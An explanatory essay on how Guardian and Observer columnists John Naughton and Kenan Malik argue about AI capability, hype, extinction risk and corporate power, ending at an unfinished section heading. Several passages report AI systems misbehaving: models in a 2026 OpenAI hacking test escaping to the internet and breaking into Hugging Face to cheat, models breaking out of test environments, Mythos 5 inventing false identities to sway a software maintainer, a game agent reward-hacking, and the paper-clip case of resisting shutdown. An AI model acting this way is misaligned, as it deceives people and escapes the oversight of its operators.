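# The Guardian's opinion columnists on AI risk and the industry

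## Who writes about AI in the Guardian and the Observer

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper that began in Manchester in 1821. The Observer, which dates from 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper, and the two had the same owner for three decades. Both have published many signed opinion articles about artificial intelligence (AI), many of them since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The writers include regular columnists, researchers and campaigners. They argue about how capable AI systems are, how dangerous they may become, and who gains when the public fears them.

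### Columns, editorials and guest pieces

A column is a regular signed article giving the opinion of a writer whom the newspaper engages. A guest piece is a signed article by an outsider, such as a researcher or a campaigner. Only editorials, which are unsigned, give the newspaper's own view. Carbon Brief, a website on climate policy, counts editorials when it tracks where British papers stand on climate action because, as Press Gazette explains, they represent a paper's formal "voice". By the same test, no column or guest piece counts as the Guardian's position on AI.

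Editors shape what outsiders write. Amana Fontanella-Khan, then opinion editor of the Guardian's American edition, told Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, that editors cut a writer's article down to its best and most interesting arguments. She also said she looks for voices that will "shift your opinion". An editor who commissions on that principle will sometimes print arguments she does not share. The choice of writers is not random, though. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, compared the Guardian with a regional Spanish daily and noted that the Guardian ran "more critical opinion articles by well-known names". A long run of such commissions may reveal an editor's taste, but it does not make any one article the paper's policy.

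The two most important columnists here both wrote for the Observer. One is John Naughton, an emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University. He was explaining new technology to Observer readers long before ChatGPT. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) quotes his March 2012 column on "big data", the very large collections of records that computers had begun to analyse. In his columns on AI, he disputes the industry's account of its own products.

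Kenan Malik is a writer and broadcaster who trained in neurobiology and the history of science and has written books on race and human nature. He is sceptical of warnings that AI will wipe out humanity. He also writes about AI more broadly. *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity* (2025), an essay on the value of knowledge and the place of AI, opens with a 1940 survey of what working-class children read outside school.

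The columns discussed here are those whose writers have made the text available themselves, in whole or in part. They are only a selection, so they cannot be used to judge how often either paper printed a given opinion.

### The sale of the Observer

Readers often encountered Naughton and Malik as Guardian writers because the Guardian's website carried the Observer's articles. The Observer had belonged to Guardian Media Group since 1993, according to North Shore News' *Guardian newspaper confirms sale of Sunday sister paper The Observer*. The Scott Trust, which owns the group, agreed in December 2024 to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, an online news company that former Times editor James Harding co-founded in 2019. More than 500 journalists from the two papers went on strike for 48 hours against the plan, according to Courthouse News' *UK's Guardian agrees sale of world's oldest Sunday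 paper*.

Tortoise paid in cash and shares and did not announce the total price. The sale left some ties between the Observer and its former owners. City AM's *Tortoise Media acquires Observer newspaper as deal finalised* reported that the Scott Trust would hold 9% of Tortoise, and that Tortoise would pay Guardian Media Group for printing, distribution and marketing for five years. Newsday reported that the trust also took a seat on each of Tortoise's editorial and commercial boards. But Harding became the Observer's editor-in-chief, and Tortoise expected to publish its first edition in the spring of 2025, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. Malik's essay on knowledge came out on 3 August 2025, after the change of owner, so it is Observer commentary and not Guardian commentary. His 2023 columns appeared while the Guardian's publisher still owned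 the Observer.

### The extinction statement and the terms of the argument

Many of the columns respond to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. In it, the center said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. The Guardian reported the statement the same day in Abdul (2023), *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*.

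Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The May statement was less specific. It gave no mechanism, date or probability and proposed no law, presumably so that people who disagreed about those things could still sign it. Because it was so short, critics had little reasoning to examine, and some, including Malik, looked instead at who had signed it and what the signatories stood to gain.

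The signatories were warning of existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) sets out the usual argument. Developers first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. They then set it to improve itself, and it comes to surpass people in nearly every field. The danger arises if they have given it a goal that is slightly wrong. In a well-known thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the goal is to make paper clips, and the machine takes resources from everything else to make more of them. It has a reason to resist people who try to turn it off, since it could then make no more paper clips, and its greater intelligence helps it resist them.

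The argument depends heavily on the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Small failures of alignment are common and occur without superhuman AI. Brookings gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing computer game in which players win points along the course. Its developers rewarded it for points, assuming that points meant winning. The program went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Those who fear extinction and those who do not mainly disagree about whether failures of this kind will grow into catastrophes as systems become more powerful.

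The AI-ethics critique focuses instead on harms that people already suffer, such as bias, surveillance, exploited labour and the concentration of power in a few companies. Sanguinetti and Palomo quote two of its best-known proponents, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who regard promises of an AI utopia and warnings of an AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". A person can consistently worry about both biased software and extinction. The dispute is mostly about attention and money, and about whether the people who warn of extinction are also causing the present harms.

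### What researchers have counted

Newspaper coverage gives some idea of how much attention each kind of AI harm receives. Several research teams have included the Guardian in their samples, but they did not separate its opinion articles from its news.

The largest of these samples is in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. The researchers searched a global news database for 40 AI-related keywords and collected English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select the articles that described negative effects of AI and sort those effects into seven risk categories. This left 12,385 articles, 2,114 of them British. The Guardian's website supplied 803 of the British articles (38%), followed by the Telegraph's with 288.

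That share probably reflects free access to the Guardian's website as well as editorial interest. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had found, partly because many of the others were behind paywalls. The Guardian's 803 articles presumably include Observer pieces, since the two papers shared the site throughout the period.

Of all the British articles, 38.0% dealt with malicious use of AI, such as fraud or disinformation, 36.8% with social, economic or environmental harm, and 21.2% with discrimination and toxic content. These figures overlap because an article could fall into several categories. They also don't show how often British journalists wrote about extinction. The category "AI system safety" covers both machines that pursue their own goals and machines that don't work very well, so it would include both a column on human extinction and a complaint about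 an unreliable chatbot.

Graves-Sandriman did a narrower count. She took 240 British newspaper articles from March to December 2023 that mentioned generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in the headline or opening, and searched them for words that expressed particular concerns. Words about misinformation appeared in 21.3% of the articles, and words about an existential threat in 12.1%, about twice the share for discrimination (6.3%). Words about job losses appeared in 5.4%. Her sample would have missed reports that used only the term "AI", as that year's extinction statement did, so the share of all AI coverage that mentioned an existential threat may have been higher.

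Her study also shows how easily opinion gets included in such counts. Its companion sample of articles on big data includes Naughton's column of March 2012, and she uses his remarks on the "astronomical scale" of the subject to illustrate how the news presented it. This is reasonable as evidence of what readers saw but misleading as evidence of what reporters wrote, and a paper with many columnists will distort the results more than a paper with few.

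Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure the tone of AI coverage using 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The Guardian had 54 headlines on AI in the first period and almost five times as many in the second. The researchers used nine features of each headline to build an index of "AI anxiety", their term for the unease that comes from presenting AI as alien and beyond human control. The Guardian had the second-highest score of the ten, behind the Manchester Evening News, though the Guardian's score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT's release.

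A high score on the index does not quite establish scaremongering. The index's nine features include question marks, pronouns and easy wording, which editors ordinarily use to attract clicks. The features are also only loosely related, with a consistency statistic of 0.587, below the 0.7 that researchers commonly ask for. Editors usually write the headlines, so a column meant to calm readers can still run under an alarming question.

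In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) analysed 836 items published between October 2019 and July 2024 in twelve English-language newspapers, including the Guardian. They used software to find 20 recurring topics and grouped these by hand into six narratives. One, "AI versus human", covers both the comparison of machines with people and the fear of extinction. The researchers found that technology company leaders often shaped the extinction story. They cite a 2023 Guardian article by the writer Evgeny Morozov for the opposite view of AI. He argued that the technology is neither artificial nor intelligent.

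Nguyen (2025), in *Conceptual Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence and AI Development in the Guardian Newspaper*, studied only the Guardian and found 33 articles that described AI as a person, an animal or a natural force. The newspaper's own Sunday columnists Naughton and Malik both object to such language.

### The publisher's own dealings with AI

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion article headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model (a program that continues a passage with words likely to follow). Fontanella-Khan had commissioned it with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. Tobitt reported that they asked GPT-3 for 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and supplied an introduction containing a promise that AI would not destroy humanity. Porr generated eight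 versions. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking into one article, which readers shared more than 46,000 times.

Charlie Beckett, who directed a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, thought the GPT-3 article was a reasonable piece of journalism but disliked its "scary robots" cliché. He found it odd that readers learned only at the end that people had written the prompts and edited the output, and he would have liked to see the raw drafts. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* reports that the computer scientist Laura Nolan called the article irresponsible because it did not make clear that GPT-3 generates text and does not think.

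Fontanella-Khan replied that she had treated the program like any human contributor. This defence is weak because editing helps human writers state their beliefs better, and they can object to the changes. GPT-3 had no belief to state, since the reassuring message was in the prompt. The article was interesting because of what the program could do, and nobody can judge that from the best passages of eight attempts. The episode is a reason to criticise how one editor presented a machine's work, but it has little bearing on columnists who write their own copy.

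The publisher's later dealings with OpenAI are more serious because they involve money. On 14 February 2025, Guardian Media Group and OpenAI announced a partnership. ChatGPT would give users summaries of Guardian journalism, with attribution and links, and the Guardian would introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, across the company, according to OpenAI (2025). Press Gazette reported that the Guardian would receive compensation for the use of its work, so the newspaper now earns income from a company it also prints attacks on.

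No published evidence shows that the agreement has changed a column. OpenAI's announcement contains nothing about editorial control. The columns that answered the extinction statement in 2023 appeared well before the deal. Malik's August 2025 essay appeared under an owner that was not a party to the deal, although the Scott Trust's 9% stake means the separation is incomplete. The publisher also has reasons to be hostile to AI companies. The consultancy H/Advisors lists the Guardian among the founders of SPUR, a coalition of news publishers formed to fight the unauthorised use of journalism by AI models.

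Influence of this kind would be hard to see from outside, because an editor can decline to commission an article. One could look for it by comparing the Guardian's opinion pages before and after February 2025, but the samples of Allaham and colleagues, Graves-Sandriman, Sanguinetti and Palomo, and Paganoni and Becerra all end before that date. For now, readers of the Guardian's later commentary should know about the agreement, but it gives them no reason to think any particular argument false.

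## Whether AI is as capable as the industry says

Naughton and Malik both think that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. Naughton bases this on how the companies talk, who repeats their claims and where the money goes, while Malik argues from the nature of meaning that no computer understands anything. Both were writing on the subject by 2018, so readers can compare their early columns with what AI systems did later.

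### Naughton on magical thinking

Naughton's Observer column *Magical thinking and AI* (5 August 2018) started from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Naughton thought this possibly the most pernicious thing Clarke ever wrote. Magic is by definition inexplicable, he reasoned, so people who accept a technology as magic see no point in asking how it works and stop criticising it. He calls treating AI this way "magical thinking".

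He found the habit among enthusiasts, who considered AI as important as the invention of the wheel, and among pessimists, who expected the first superintelligent machine to wipe out humanity or keep people as pets. He wrote that the people with the strongest convictions in both camps seemed to know the least about the technology.

A blogger replied within days in Velcro City's *No such thing as magic*, agreeing with most of the column but objecting that Naughton had misread Clarke. On this reading, Clarke, a well-known debunker of the paranormal, meant stage magic, which baffles only those who don't know how the trick is done. If that is right, Naughton's premise fails, because conjuring tricks have explanations. But that doesn't weaken his conclusion, because an audience that knows it is watching a trick wants to know how it works, which is the attitude he was recommending.

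The remark about knowledge no longer holds up well, because some of the people most worried about AI now run the research. In *Monday 14 September, 2026*, an entry on his blog Memex 1.1, Naughton (2026) himself quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki may be mistaken, but he knows the field well.

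### Hype, power and money

Naughton posts his columns, in full or just the opening, on his blog Memex 1.1, which he also sends out as a newsletter. In January 2019 he wrote about the press in *Media credulity and AI hype*. He summed up the technology giants' story as saying that AI may have odd glitches, but on balance it will be good for humanity, and in any case nobody can stop it. He described this story as one part fact, three parts corporate cant and one part fantasy from "geeks who regularly inhale their own exhaust". The claim that nobody can stop AI works in much the same way as the word "magic", since if it were true, there would be no point in arguing about whether to allow the technology.

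He also objected to the name "AI". In an older column excerpted on the same page as Naughton's *An interesting experiment with LLMs*, he called it the most pernicious euphemism in the industry's vocabulary, a grand label for error-prone machine learning. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that humanising such programs was daft and that people should worry about corporate grabs and environmental damage.

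He also often argues that corporations are already superintelligent machines, because a large company has more brainpower than any individual, outlives its staff and pursues shareholder value whatever the damage. Naughton (2025) repeated the point in the 26 November entry of *Monday 1 December, 2025* and called much of the speculation about living under superintelligent machines "fatuous", since we already know what it is like. He acknowledged that this was a metaphor. It is a useful one, but it doesn't justify calling the speculation fatuous. Corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and go to prison. If corporations still do as much harm as he thinks, that is a reason to worry about a machine that is just as single-minded but has no employees to restrain it.

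In a column of 20 February 2026, Naughton discussed a paper by two Cambridge researchers, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, who predict an "intention economy". Social media companies sell advertisers people's attention. In the new market, Naughton (2026) explained in *Friday 6 March, 2026*, companies would use chatbots to learn what people intend to do, from buying cinema tickets to voting, and would sell that information. This warning assumes that chatbots are fairly capable, because the companies would have nothing to sell if their chatbots could not work out what users wanted. Naughton's case against the companies' power is therefore in some tension with the suggestion that their products are mostly hype.

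He has been more consistent about AI investment. Naughton (2025), in *Wednesday 22 October, 2025*, posted the opening of a column comparing the AI boom with the speculation before the crash of 1929. He cited the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's observation that people in every bubble believe they can get rich without doing much work, and he wrote of "the crash that will follow when it bursts". In June 2026 he was still calling AI investment a bubble. On 7 September he added that the companies lose heavily on inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, because it takes so much computing. He expects open-source models running on people's own devices to replace the companies' services, and thinks the necessary hardware will be in our pockets within two years.

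Some of the evidence supports him. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *22 February 2026*, reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had never completed the $100 billion investment in OpenAI it announced in 2025, and had replaced it with a $30 billion one. OpenAI was telling investors that it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, after earlier announcing commitments of $1.4 trillion with no timeline. Even the smaller sum, Evans pointed out, comes to about $120 billion a year. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recorded doubts in August about whether the leading labs would ever make a lasting profit. But Anthropic went public in November, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to the Associated Press. Investors might have valued it that highly whether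 or not there was a bubble.

A crash would be weak evidence about AI's capability. In October 2025 Naughton recommended an essay by Dave Karpf on the dotcom crash, in which telecommunications firms ran out of their investors' cash, went bankrupt and sold their still-working bandwidth at bargain prices.

### Where Naughton has moved

Naughton was never hostile to the technology itself. Naughton (2015), in *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"*, described himself as a follower of Doug Engelbart, the computing pioneer who wanted machines to augment human intellect, as "power steering for the mind". He has paid for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, almost since it came out. Naughton (2026), in *Monday 22 June, 2026*, called Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user supplies, the most useful and imaginative AI available. His estimate of what these systems can do without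 a person directing them has changed.

An incident in July 2026 seems to have influenced Naughton most. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and told the models to attack targets inside a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software they could reach, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Naughton, who had classed such fears as magical thinking eight years earlier, concluded in his essay of 14 September that AI companies are close to building "machines that are beyond their control".

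He has not concluded that the machines have minds. In the same essay he teased the former New York Times columnist David Brooks for seeing moral agency in the messages that the escaped agents sent one another, and described AI agents as "just artefacts" to which people have given some freedom. In November he praised an analysis of the incident by Erik Larsen, who would begin with the prompt, the objective and the permissions. An engineer can lose control of a thing that has no will, so the two positions are compatible. But the evidence for "beyond their control" is weaker than the phrase suggests, because OpenAI had asked for hacking and had removed the safeguards. Its containment failed, but the case doesn't show how often models with their safeguards on will escape their operators' control.

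Three columns that Naughton posted in the autumn, all in Naughton (2026), *Friday 13 November, 2026*, show how much he now concedes about AI's abilities. On 26 October he wrote about Scion, a system that Anthropic built with its own AI tools to manage changes to its software. The standard program, git, was having trouble handling as many as 30,000 updates in a day. Anthropic finished in five months a job that, by Naughton's account, would once have taken four years. He called it an amazing feat. In 2019 he might have noticed that the story came from the company selling the tools, and that nobody had built Scion the old way for comparison. He did deny that programming is dead, because many people can't say clearly what they want from software and need a programmer to tease it out.

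Naughton's 2 November column was about a flaw in PHP, the software that assembles a large share of web pages on demand. Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before its public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours afterwards, and then millions. Naughton blamed language models, which he called "super-competent zombies" with no apparent concept of ethical behaviour. Cloudflare's figures don't identify the attackers, however, so they don't establish how much of the surge was due to AI.

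A week later Naughton posted the most traditionally sceptical of the three. Researchers writing in Nature had prompted a language model with a passage about medieval church architecture, trained a new model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They call this "model collapse". Naughton compares it to photocopying a photocopy, and fears it will spread as human-written text runs out, which will happen by 2032 according to one study. But repeated copying is a problem only if the original is lost, and AI companies can still train on the human text they started with. Model collapse remains a risk to manage, but nothing in the 2026 results suggests that it has begun to hold back the leading models.

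### Malik's argument from meaning

Malik's case doesn't depend on what the companies say, and so in one way it is more ambitious. Malik (2022), in *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, an Observer column of 11 December 2022, opened with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written in his style. He thought the prose stolid and the attempt impressive. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT finds statistical regularities in a huge body of human writing and uses them to predict which words should come next.
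2. A computer manipulates symbols according to rules or patterns, and these do not specify what the symbols mean.
3. Human symbols have meaning because people live among other thinking, feeling and talking beings, "embodied and embedded in the world".
4. A computer has no such life.
5. So a program can write fluently without understanding a word of it.

Malik supported this with examples of ChatGPT's mistakes. It could write a grade A essay, but it would tell users that if one woman can produce a baby in nine months, nine women can produce one in a single month. It said that a kilo of beef weighs more than a kilo of compressed air, and it recommended crushed glass as a health supplement. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, banned the chatbot's answers because so many were wrong but looked right. Malik called ChatGPT a "mimic that knows not whereof it speaks", a phrase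 he borrowed from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

Malik (2018) had made the core of the argument four years earlier in *Debating Humans and Machines*, using several of the same sentences about Project Debater, an IBM program that argued in public against human opponents in San Francisco and competed well against them. Each side had four minutes to open, four to rebut and two to conclude. The program drew on hundreds of millions of articles and some prepared arguments. It made a joke about having no blood to boil. It also added the word "voiceover" to the end of a sentence, probably because it had copied the line from a video transcript.

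In that column Malik rejected the reply that a machine could learn what a word means from its links with other words. A program can connect "cat" with "animal", "four legs" and "miaow", but he wrote that relating one word to another doesn't establish what either means. People also learn words from other words, but they can connect those words to a world they share.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks. Malik holds that the rules of meaning lie partly outside our heads, in social memory and convention. If so, much meaning is already in what people have written, and a model trained on that writing has absorbed some of the conventions. Naughton likes the psychologist Alison Gopnik's description of language models as "cultural technologies", tools that give people access to what others have learned, like a library with a tireless and overimaginative librarian. Malik could answer that a library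 is full of meaning but understands none of it. That seems fair, but a library is still more than a mimic, and people can do a great many things with one.

### Understanding, performance and harm

Malik's claim that computers understand nothing implies a limit on what they can do only if the task in question requires understanding. In 2018 he argued that debating does. He wrote that it takes an ability to listen, a grasp of the audience's psychology and nous, and that the debating program was weakest at these. For a while the evidence supported him. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, IBM's Noam Slonim said that across 80 topics the program performed decently but fell somewhat short of expert human debaters.

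By 2022 Malik was defending the argument differently. When ChatGPT wrote good student essays, he endorsed educator John Warner's suggestion that this mainly reflected what schools reward. Warner may well be right about schools. But if every task a machine masters turns out not to have needed understanding, the argument is no longer useful for predicting which tasks machines will master.

The mistakes have the same weakness as evidence. Malik expected GPT-4, the next version, to make fewer errors, and he distinguished such "incremental improvement" from the fundamental problem of meaning. If engineers can remove the mistakes without solving that problem, the mistakes are poor evidence of it. ChatGPT's mistake about the nine women and their baby showed that it was unreliable in December 2022, but not why or for how long it would remain so.

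Mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who infers from the argument that AI's performance is limited. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quoted the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Both proofs exist in versions for Lean, a program that checks each step by formal rules. Lean works entirely on what Malik calls the outside of symbols, so it can verify a theorem about waves without any understanding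 of what a wave is.

So "mimic" is the wrong word, at least for what the best systems produce. Malik had already partly given it up in 2025, when he listed mathematical problems among the things at which AI could surpass people. The proofs don't bear on his claim about understanding, which may be true, but nobody can infer from that claim what the machines will be unable to do.

It is even weaker evidence about harm. Someone who eats crushed glass on a chatbot's advice is hurt even if the chatbot doesn't know what glass is. Malik recognised this, and ended his 2022 column by warning that machines that are better than people at spreading misinformation raise questions that should not wait. More recent cases go well beyond bad advice. Naughton's September essay reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model invented false identities to influence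 the maintainer of a piece of open-source software, though nobody had told it to deceive them. The maintainer's problem would be the same whether or not Mythos 5 understood the concept of a lie.

### The forecasts and the results of 2026

Malik's third column on capability was about the industry's promises. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a chatbot roughly as good as its American rivals, built at a fraction of the cost and with inferior chips. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, published on 2 February, Malik (2025) argued that R1 tore away the "veil of mystique" with which Silicon Valley had surrounded AI, though it was no technical advance. If a hedge fund's offshoot could match the best models cheaply, the American companies had no miraculous secret, and building ever larger models was not the only way forward.

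This is a good argument against the companies' claim to be special but a poor one against their claims about the technology, because a powerful technology doesn't become less powerful when it gets cheaper, and more people then have it.

Malik also cited an audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sites. DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims in response to 30% of questions and gave no answer to 53%, compared with 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. He took this to mean that DeepSeek was just as prone to error as the others, but it did somewhat worse on the questions it answered, getting about 64% wrong (30 out of 47) compared with about 51% for the others (40 out of 78). Either rate is dreadful for a source of news, though a news audit is not much of a guide to how well the same models write code or do mathematics.

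Malik then went through what he called "fantasy claims", some of which have held up better than others. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said almost a decade before Malik's column that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and that nations should stop training them. Hinton's deadline passed with radiologists still at work, and Musk's has now passed too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could double the human lifespan within five to ten years, a deadline that has not yet arrived. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was confident that his company had worked out how to make AGI. He also said that AI agents might start to "join the workforce" that year. The first claim is hard to judge from outside the company. Given what Naughton reports about Scion, the second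 looks about right, and Malik should not have grouped it with the others.

The models are still uneven, which counts against Musk's version. Systems of a generation that was proving famous conjectures still got some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collected 544 questions that are easy for people, building them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because the team looked for weak spots, 14% is not the rate at which a model fails in ordinary use.

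This part of Malik's case has lasted best. He wrote in 2022 that ChatGPT was persuasive when it was wrong, and people who use its successors still can't tell from the prose which answers to trust. The gap between 97% and 86% matters most where one mistake can do serious damage and nobody is checking, as with an agent that works unattended for hours. In mathematics, anyone can easily check OpenAI's proofs by running Lean on them, and need not take the company's word. No such program exists for claims that an agent is safe, that a model saved four years of work or that a business will one day make money. Naughton's 2018 advice to keep asking how the thing works still applies to those claims.

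## Whether fear of extinction protects the companies

Malik doesn't expect machines to threaten humanity any time soon because, he says, they understand nothing. In four Observer columns between February 2018 and March 2024, he also argued that the fear of such machines is itself harmful and benefits the companies that build them. He gave three reasons: people are responsible for the harms we blame on AI, a plan to give AI "human values" doesn't settle whose values it will serve, and a company that calls its product dangerous has an excuse to keep outsiders from examining it.

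### The Reid case and moral outsourcing

*Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023) was published twelve days after the extinction statement, in response to it. It begins with Randal Quran Reid, a young African American man whom police in Georgia arrested in November 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect, and he spent six days in jail. Malik blamed the people involved more than the software, writing that "there is no machine without a human", and he thought cases like Reid's belonged at the centre of the debate about AI.

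The record of the case bears him out. Reid (2023), in *Complaint for Damages*, gave his account when he sued the sheriff and a detective. Together with The New York Times' *‘Thousands of Dollars for Something I Didn’t Do’* (2023), it shows who decided what:

1. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, outside New Orleans, signed a contract with Clearview AI, whose software looks for a face among billions of photos copied from the web. According to Reid, the sheriff set no proper policy for its use and gave his officers too little training.
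2. In July 2022 a detective was looking for men who had bought designer handbags with a stolen card. He accepted the software's match between Reid and a man on the shop's security video.
3. He did not check where Reid had been at the time.
4. He swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had named Reid, and did not mention the software.
5. A judge signed the warrant the same afternoon, apparently through an app that lets officers get approval in minutes.
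6. Police in Baton Rouge obtained a second warrant on the strength of the first identification, without knowing how the sheriff's office had made it.
7. Police outside Atlanta arrested Reid although he told them he had never been to Louisiana, and the jail held him for Louisiana officers to collect.

Reid's lawyer sent the sheriff's office photos and videos of Reid on 30 November. An hour later an officer rang to say the police were withdrawing the warrant, because Reid had a mole on his face and the thief did not. The detective had looked up Reid's driving licence photo in July and could presumably have noticed the difference then. The sheriff's office paid Reid $200,000 in May 2025 without admitting fault, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

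Malik called the mistake of overlooking these people "moral outsourcing", a term he took from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury. It means blaming machines for human decisions. For example, we say that AI will eliminate jobs, when employers and governments will decide whether to eliminate them. Malik thought the habit also harms regulation, because people come to see regulation as protection from machines, imposed from above, when it could be a way of deciding together how to use them.

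But blaming the user can also protect a company. Clearview told customers in its guidelines that its results were "indicative and not definitive" and that they had to do their own research. After Reid's arrest, its chief executive similarly said that a match is only the start of an investigation. This is sensible advice, but it also puts the police at fault whenever the software is wrong. Malik also held the software's makers responsible, but a manufacturer could quote most of his column in its own defence.

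The software can also undermine human checks on it. In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of Robert Dillon, a crabber whom Florida police had arrested after a false match. A witness had picked Dillon's photo out of a line-up, but the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) explains that this proves little, because a false match often resembles the suspect, and a witness will tend to choose the lookalike over random faces. The police still behaved badly by not telling the court that a restaurant worker had called the suspect a regular customer, though Dillon lived five hours away.

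Dillon was the fifteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. Malik wrote in 2023 that all the victims so far were black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Dillon is white, that most of the others are black, and that the best algorithms now show very little difference between groups. If the software has improved and police are still arresting the wrong people, Malik was right to emphasize the role of the police more than the software.

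Systems that act for long periods without supervision are harder for him to explain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning blame for a computer's decisions the "responsibility gap". According to the Blog of the APA (2023), it is hard to make a clear case against either the developers or the institutions that use the system. A writer for AIhub thinks AI agents make this worse, because what they do depends on training data, objectives, design and live inputs that no one person fully controls.

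People chose to run those tests, so Malik's principle that there is no machine without a human still holds, but it explains less here than it did in Reid's case. At every step of that case, someone approved a decision they had the authority to reject, and a rule requiring more evidence before an arrest would have stopped the process, whereas nobody approved the break-ins. The principle still helps to decide who should pay for the damage, but preventing another incident also requires studying the machine.

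### Whose values an aligned machine would serve

In November 2023 OpenAI's board sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, thought fear of a rogue AI had probably driven the sacking. He used the episode to attack alignment, which companies describe as making AI follow human values and intent. He wrote that this sounds reasonable until one asks what human values are, who defines them and what happens when they clash. His example was Britain's new Online Safety Act, because people disagree about whether protection from online harm should come before free speech and privacy.

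He then argued that algorithms discriminate against minorities "precisely because they are aligned to human values". Developers train them on records from a society full of discrimination, and the algorithms reproduce it in courts, hospitals and recruitment, so on this view alignment has already succeeded and the result is unjust.

The meaning of "aligned" has changed here, though, from serving the designers' intentions to resembling their society. If a company trains software on its past hiring decisions to find good staff, and the software learns to reject women, an engineer would call it misaligned because it defeats the company's purpose, even though it matches the company's habits. So unless the company wanted to reject women, Malik's best example of successful alignment may be an example of failure.

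Getting a system to follow any intention at all is a separate problem from choosing the intention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect the first problem to be hard, which the boat race and the paper-clip machine illustrate: people specify their wishes badly, and a capable system may resist correction. Both difficulties arise whoever sets the goal, whether a dictator or a charity.

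Malik's question becomes more urgent if engineers succeed at alignment. A machine that reliably does what its owner wants gives the owner more power, and if a handful of companies own all such machines, everyone else depends on what those companies intend. Malik is right that alignment can't settle the politics of AI, but this doesn't weaken the case for working on it, as he suggests.

### Wells, OpenAI and the Egbert manoeuvre

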